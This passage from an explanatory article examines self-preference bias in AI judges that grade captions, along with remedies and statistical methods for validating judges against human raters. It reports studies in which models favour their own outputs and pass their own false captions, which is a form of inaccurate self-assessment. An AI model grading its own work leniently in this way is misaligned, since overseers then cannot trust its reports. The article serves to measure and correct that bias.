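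The training minimises disagreement among the judges' ratings. Zhang and colleagues report that it reduced the spread of ratings between judges by up to 63.4% and raised the average correlation with human judgments by 24.7%. A relative increase of that size would raise a correlation of 0.65 to 0.81.

The correlation with people is the more important result, because the judges were bound to agree more after training that rewarded agreement. It shows that the consensus was closer to human opinion than the average single judge on these tests, but doesn't guarantee the same elsewhere. If four of five judges misread a bar in a chart as 45 and one correctly reads it as 42, training towards agreement will penalise the correct judge. *Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling*, by Liu, Xu and colleagues, carries the same risk because it also uses a group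 of models without human labels.

### Disguising the author

Researchers can also try to make it harder for a judge to recognise its own answers. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Taslim Mahbub and Shi Feng had models answer multiple-choice questions on passages of about 4,200 words and give a reason for each answer. A judge compared its own answer with another model's. To disguise the judge's answer, a separate model replaced two words in it with synonyms, leaving the chosen option unchanged.

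The table gives results for four of the nine judges. The accuracy columns cover only pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right. The recognition columns show how often the judge picked out its own answer when asked which one it had written.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Recognition before | Recognition after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
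| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Accuracy rose for all four models, but three still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. Mahbub and Feng attribute the improvement to weaker self-recognition. The table gives this explanation only limited support, since Mistral-Small improved most even though it had hardly ever recognised its own answers.

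Worse writing is an unlikely explanation. Thirty annotators compared 500 answers before and after the change and saw no difference in quality. The new words also affected a judge much less when it compared answers by two other models. But the change can also make a judge less likely to choose its own answer when that answer is correct. Over all pairs with one correct answer, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges and fell for three. The largest fall was 2.8 points, for DeepSeek-V3.

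In the more thorough disguise mentioned earlier, the judge paraphrased the rival's answer into the judge's own style. This made self-preference worse, apparently because the two answers then differed only in content.

To compare the influence of style and content, Mahbub and Feng swapped the reasons given for the two options. Each judge now saw its own wrong option with a reason written by the rival, and the rival's correct option with a reason written by the judge. The three stronger models became more likely to choose the correct option, which the researchers take to mean that familiar style can outweigh agreement on content. However, the swap changed the arguments as well as the style, because a judge that writes a reason for an option supplies the arguments most likely to persuade itself.

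Some of the bias that the disguise targets may not be self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their baseline to this task, Llama 4 Scout had an excess self-preference of 6.5 percentage points, but Llama 3.1 8B, like Qwen2.5-7B, had none.

Rewording a caption to hide its author could reduce the judge's bias toward familiar wording, but it would not address misreadings of the image. If a caption describes a sleeping cat that isn't in the image, changing "sleeps" to "dozes" leaves the invented cat in place. Synonyms can also make a true chart caption false, as when "soared" replaces "rose".

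### Checking one requirement at a time

Another approach is to leave less room for a general impression. Rubric-based grading does this by having the judge check individual requirements, as in the study by Pombal and colleagues, which used twelve judges and three text benchmarks:

- IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas.
- LiveCodeBench supplied 177 programming problems, with 5,685 tests that the code had to pass.
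- HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 requirements, many of them matters of opinion.

On IFEval, the researchers also had judges score whole answers and compare pairs. Self-preference was much stronger in pairwise comparison than with rubrics, perhaps because a judge can more easily pick out its own answer when it sees two side by side. Self-preference was similar with rubrics and whole-answer scores, so a developer who already scores captions one by one should not expect a rubric alone to remove the bias.

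Clear requirements did not prevent favouritism either. Most judges had a ratio above 1 in programming, where each requirement was a test that the code either passed or failed. GPT-5 had a ratio of 20.15, but it was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A high ratio can come from a small number of mistakes. For example, a judge that wrongly passes 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own has a ratio of 20.

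On HealthBench, after adjusting for its general strictness, GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points out of 100 more than the reference panel did. The same difference was 10.9 points for Gemma 3 4B, the smallest Gemma model in the study. Both Llama judges, however, were harder on their own failures than on those of unrelated models.

Self-preference was stronger for requirements that describe a fault, such as being too wordy, and for topics such as communication and emergency referrals, and weaker for requirements about following instructions. Removing requirements on which the judges often disagreed also reduced the bias, but for charts this could remove the hardest and most important checks, such as checking the value of an unlabelled bar.

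More reasoning did not reduce the bias. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned at high effort on IFEval, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.63.

### Forcing a choice on each quality

Yang and colleagues kept pairwise comparison but had the judge pick the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that wins at least three of the five wins overall. Comparing one quality at a time is meant to reduce the influence of the judge's overall liking for an answer's style.

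To decide which models needed the remedy, the researchers applied their measure of bias to pairs of answers of nearly equal quality and checked whether each model could judge at all. To pass this check, a model had to choose the better answer in at least 80 of 100 pairs whose grades differed by at least 2.5 points out of 10. Without the check, a model that chose at random could appear unbiased. Thirteen of the 20 models passed. Of those, six clearly favoured themselves, four clearly favoured others, and three were close to neutral.

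The researchers tried the remedy on four models that strongly preferred their own answers, and bias fell by 31.5% on average. Most of that came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, from 0.307 to about 0.09. Bias in the other three must have fallen by an average of only about 10% to 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure. One of them, Gemma 3 12B, had failed the ability check with 78 correct choices, so its result is weaker evidence.

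The five-way choice reduced bias in all four models, while asking for reasoning before a single verdict sometimes increased it. The judges remained about as good at choosing between clearly unequal answers.

This method would need changes before it could check whether captions are factual, because accuracy is only one of five votes. A caption with an invented cat could lose on accuracy and still beat a true caption by 4 votes to 1. A developer could give accuracy a veto, but the judge would still have to find the error, and it may have missed the same error when it wrote the caption.

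### What has been tried with images

Only the first two remedies in the table below have been tested on images to see whether they reduce self-preference or repeated errors. Checking claims one at a time has helped vision-language models correct answers about images, but that work didn't measure whether it also made them grade other models' outputs more fairly.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Evidence | Remaining weakness |
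|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated judge | Favour for familiar text, and repeated misreading | Images: a second model caught 52% to 71% of wrong clicks on screenshots, against 17% to 36% for the same model. Text: leakage was 23.6% with the same model as teacher and judge, and 2.8% with a distant relative (*Preference Leakage*). | Training links are often secret, and unrelated models share some errors. |
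| A weighted panel (Pomms) | Preferences of individual judges | Images: philautia score of 0.15, against 1.08 for GPT-4o, with similar agreement with people on Nebula (Koyama and colleagues) | Agreement was lower on Flickr8k-Expert, and each caption needs five models. |
| Training towards consensus (UDA) | Biased verdicts on particular pairs | Text: correlation with people up 24.7% (Zhang and colleagues) | It can reinforce errors that most judges share. |
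| Replacing words with synonyms | Recognisable wording | Text: accuracy up 3 to 7 points for four judges whose own answer was wrong (*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*) | The content stays the same, and so does any misreading. |
| Checking one requirement at a time | General impressions and direct contests | Text: less self-preference than in pairwise comparison (Pombal and colleagues) | It was no clear improvement on single scores, and bias remained even with objective tests. |
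| A forced choice on each quality | An overall liking for one answer's style | Text: bias down 31.5% on average in four models (Yang and colleagues) | One model accounts for most of the gain, and a false caption can still win. |

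## Checking the judge against human raters

None of these remedies guarantees a fair judge. To find out how fairly a judge grades its own captions, a developer needs to compare its grades with human grades on a sample of the same captions.

The sample should contain randomly drawn captions from every generator, including the judge. Captions that the judge corrected but did not write should go in a separate group. The organisers should remove model names and any formatting that could identify the model, shuffle the captions, and hide the judge's verdicts from the raters.

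At least three people then mark each sentence as correct or wrong, as annotators did for the chart captions. This takes longer than giving one verdict per caption, but raters are less likely to miss an error in the middle of a paragraph, and the marks show which claims the raters disagree about.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

Raters agree on many sentences by chance. If two people each mark 80% of sentences correct without looking at the picture, they will still agree on about 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

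κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two agree on 90% of sentences, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Fleiss' kappa uses the same formula for three or more raters. Observed agreement is the share of rater pairs that agree on a sentence, averaged over all sentences. If three raters split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, so that sentence counts as 1/3. Chance agreement is based on the pooled marks of all raters. If 80% of those marks are "correct", chance agreement is again 0.68.

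Correcting for chance agreement can lower an agreement score considerably. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) lists a dataset in which people answered yes-or-no questions about climate articles. Pairs of raters gave the same answer 79% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, which makes this correction, was 0.57.

Cohen's kappa can measure how well the judge agrees with the raters' majority verdict. If the raters barely agree with one another, the organisers should first fix the raters' instructions, because there is no clear standard to hold the judge to.

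### Why the judge's own captions need separate figures

Suppose six models write 100 captions each, and one of them judges all 600. It agrees with people on 475 of the 500 captions by other models (95%) and on 70 of its own 100. Its overall agreement is 91%, which looks good even though it disagrees with people on 30% of its own captions.

Agreement also doesn't show whether those 30 mistakes were too lenient or too harsh. Two separate rates do:

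- Sensitivity is the share of factual captions that the judge passes.
- Specificity is the share of false captions that it rejects.

The pass rate combines correct passes and mistaken ones:

pass rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Here the true rate is the share of captions that are factual. Solving for it gives

true rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

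Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the screening test is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI judges and adds a confidence interval.

In a hypothetical example, a judge passes 61% of its own captions and has a sensitivity of 0.9. Its specificity on other models' captions is 0.8. If its specificity were the same on its own captions, their true accuracy would be (0.61 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.59, close to the pass rate. But if the judge rejects only half of its own false captions, their true accuracy is (0.61 + 0.5 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.5 − 1) = 0.28. The pass rate then overstates accuracy by more than a factor of two, and checking the judge on other models' captions would not reveal the error.

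A judge's error rates vary from one generator to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had text judges assess two small models' reasoning on biology questions. Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen 2.5's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the error rates measured on Qwen's answers widened that gap to 33 points.

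A difference in error rates doesn't prove favouritism. Fiedler's other judge, Gemma 4, also passed only 75% of the correct answers by the related model Gemma 3, but 98% of Qwen's. Researchers still need to compare how a judge grades its own bad captions with how it grades equally bad captions from other models.

The correction also fails when the judge can't tell factual captions from false ones, because sensitivity + specificity − 1 is then zero. This happens with the final captions from a loop that runs until the judge passes one. The judge has passed all of these captions, so its sensitivity on them is 1 and its specificity is 0. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a judge reported no problems in a batch of an AI agent's conversations. Without human labels, a reported problem rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate.

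### Combining a few human labels with many machine grades

A small human-labelled sample can also correct the judge's average. Suppose the judge passes 61% of 10,000 of its own captions as factual. People check a random 200 of them and find 28% factual, while the judge passed 62% of the same 200. The judge's pass rate was 34 points too high on the sample, so the estimate for all 10,000 is 61 − 34 = 27%.

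This method is called prediction-powered inference, after the 2023 paper by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that a poor judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. However, the human raters must label a random sample of the captions in question. If they label only other models' captions, they will measure the judge's error on those captions instead.

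A later version, introduced by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) in *PPI++*, gives the judge an adjustable weight λ:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all captions − judge's rate on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. λ is chosen from the data to make the estimate as precise as possible, so the estimate is essentially never worse than one from the human labels alone.

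The number of human labels needed depends on how good the judge is. For the invented case, the table shows roughly how many of the judge's own captions people would have to label to estimate the true rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. It assumes random sampling and unlimited machine grades.

| Method | Labels needed if specificity is 0.8 | Labels needed if specificity is 0.5 |
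|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 370 | 310 |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | 370 | 2,000 |
| PPI++ | 190 | 270 |

PPI++ halves the number of labels needed with the better judge but saves few with the worse one. With the worse judge, Rogan and Gladen's correction requires over six times as many labels as ignoring the judge.

Lee and colleagues calculate that their correction is more precise than human labels alone only when the judge's sensitivity and specificity, if equal, are both above about 0.85. None of the seven judges they tested on people's preferences between chatbot answers was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. They estimate that about 200 labels would give an interval less than 10 percentage points wide in an easier case, where the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 and passes 30% of outputs. The corrected pass rate in that case is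 zero, so most developers will probably need more labels.

One advantage of their correction is that it still works when the share of factual captions differs between the labelled set and the full set, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. A developer could therefore reuse labels from an earlier batch by the same generator. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides sample-size formulas and software for planning a new study.

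### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

Calderon and colleagues' alternative annotator test addresses a different question, which is whether a judge agrees with a group of raters about as well as its members agree with one another. For yes-or-no verdicts on captions, it works like this:

1. At least three people and the judge label the same captions.
2. The researchers set one person aside. For each caption, they compare how many of the remaining people agree with the judge and how many agree with the person set aside. Whichever has more support wins the caption, and a tie counts as a win for both.
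3. The judge beats that person if its share of wins is significantly greater than the person's share minus an allowance, ε.
4. The researchers repeat this for every person and adjust for having run several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

The allowance reflects the lower cost of a machine judge. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts. If the judge wins 88% of captions and an expert wins 93%, the judge only has to beat 73%, so it can pass despite being somewhat worse than the expert.

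The recommended sample is 50 to 100 items. With an allowance (ε) of 0.2, most of the best judges passed with fewer than 100 items, while an allowance of 0.1 typically required 100 to 150. On three of the ten datasets, adding items did not help at 0.1. Results also varied within a dataset. On photographs of skin lesions, the models passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A caption judge could likewise be good enough at checking colours but not chart values.

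The test requires the same people to label many of the same items, which crowdsourced projects often can't arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It replaces one human label per item with the judge's and measures how much agreement changes, using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that also handles missing ratings and ordered scales. By default, disagreement may rise by no more than 10%.

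With step-by-step reasoning, the 18 models tested passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. None passed on Flickr8k-Expert, the ratings of photograph captions from 2013. The raters' alpha on that dataset was 0.87, so a judge could lower it only to about 0.857 and still pass. Gemini 3.7 Flash came closest, at 0.85. The captions are older than all the judges, so self-preference can't explain the failures.

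Neither test separates the judge's own outputs from others unless the researchers split the data themselves. If only one caption in ten is its own, a judge could pass and still approve most of its own errors. A developer who wants to rely on self-grading should run the test on the judge's own captions alone.

### The 200-caption check in Dr.V

*Dr.V* (Luo, Wu et al., 2025) validated GPT-4o as a judge of video captions. Its benchmark has 10,000 questions about 4,974 videos, and 1,000 of the questions ask for a caption. GPT-4o graded all the captions from the ten models tested.

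The researchers checked GPT-4o's verdicts on 200 random examples from the caption task. Two people reviewed each example independently, and a third settled any disagreements. GPT-4o matched the human verdict in 197 of the 200 cases (98.5%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.96. The paper doesn't report how often the first two reviewers agreed.

This agreement is very high, but the task was easier to grade than free description. Each model received several sets of details, such as a person, a red car and the action "drive", and had to choose the correct set and write a caption from it, so the judge mainly had to check whether the caption contained the right details.

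This check provides almost no evidence about self-grading. GPT-4o was one of the ten models it graded, but Luo and colleagues don't report agreement separately for each generator. If the sample was spread evenly, about 20 of the 200 captions were GPT-4o's own. It scored itself 72.3% on this task, so only five or six of those 20 would have been false. If all three disagreements were false captions of its own that it passed, its specificity on its own captions would be only about 0.5, and overall agreement would still be 98.5%.

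Other results in the paper are weak evidence that GPT-4o did not strongly favour its own captions. The researchers put the same 1,000 questions to four of the models in three formats. GPT-4o trailed Gemini 1.5 Pro by 1.7 points on yes-or-no questions and 2.4 on multiple choice, where most grading only required matching an answer key. On captions, where GPT-4o was the judge, it trailed by 3.6. If it had strongly favoured its own captions, its deficit would probably have shrunk. The evidence is weak because writing a caption is a different skill from choosing an option.

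### Limits of human raters

Human labels are expensive. If three people mark each sentence in 300 eight-sentence captions, they make 7,200 judgments for each generator. Luo and colleagues, whose annotators were doctoral students, say the cost and time of annotation limit how much they can expand their dataset.

People also disagree, and how much depends on the question. Across the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues used, the raters' alpha ranged from 0.01 to 0.90. It was below 0.2 on most of the datasets that asked which of two generated outputs was better. Passing the test means little when agreement is that low, because in simulations a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. The researchers therefore recommend an alpha of at least 0.2. Asking whether a sentence contradicts the picture should produce more agreement than asking which caption is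 better.

Even careful human raters make mistakes. People who answered the questions in *Dr.V* were right 95.3% of the time on average, with 99.6% accuracy for colours but only about 90% for actions, the order of events, and changing properties such as speed. Raters may also overlook small details in a crowded photograph or misread unlabelled chart values. Zooming in on the relevant part of the image, or giving raters the chart's data table, should help.

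Fluent writing may sway people as well as models. If both miss the same errors in fluent text, the judge will look better than it is. Suppose a judge rejects 50 of 100 false captions, and the raters overlook the errors in 20 of the 50 it passes. They will then count only 80 false captions, so the judge's specificity will appear to be 50/80 = 0.63 instead of 0.5. Adding raters with the same weakness won't fix this. Omar and colleagues describe biases shared by people and models as a limitation of every test that relies on human labels.

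### When a model may grade its own captions

A model can reasonably act as a first filter for its own captions if people audit what it passes. In the invented case with a specificity of 0.5, the filter would remove half of the false captions and a tenth of the factual ones. But 59% of the captions it passed would be false, compared with 14% if its specificity were 0.8. An audit of 100 randomly chosen passes would easily reveal the difference. If the auditors find no errors in 100 passes, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all passes are false. To lower that limit to 1%, they would need about 300 passes without an error.

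Self-grading can also track progress between versions of one model, provided that the grader's error rates stay the same. The change in the pass rate equals the change in the true rate multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.5, a real improvement of 10 points shows up as 4. This doesn't work if the model used its own grades for revision or training.

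Self-grades should not decide whether the model's captions are better than a competitor's unless people have measured its error rates on both sets.

A validation also applies only to the judge that was tested. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that replacing a text judge with a newer version can change the scores of identical answers, and that newer versions are not always better. A developer can run the new judge on the old labelled captions at little cost. But if the new model also writes the captions, people will have to label a fresh sample of its captions.
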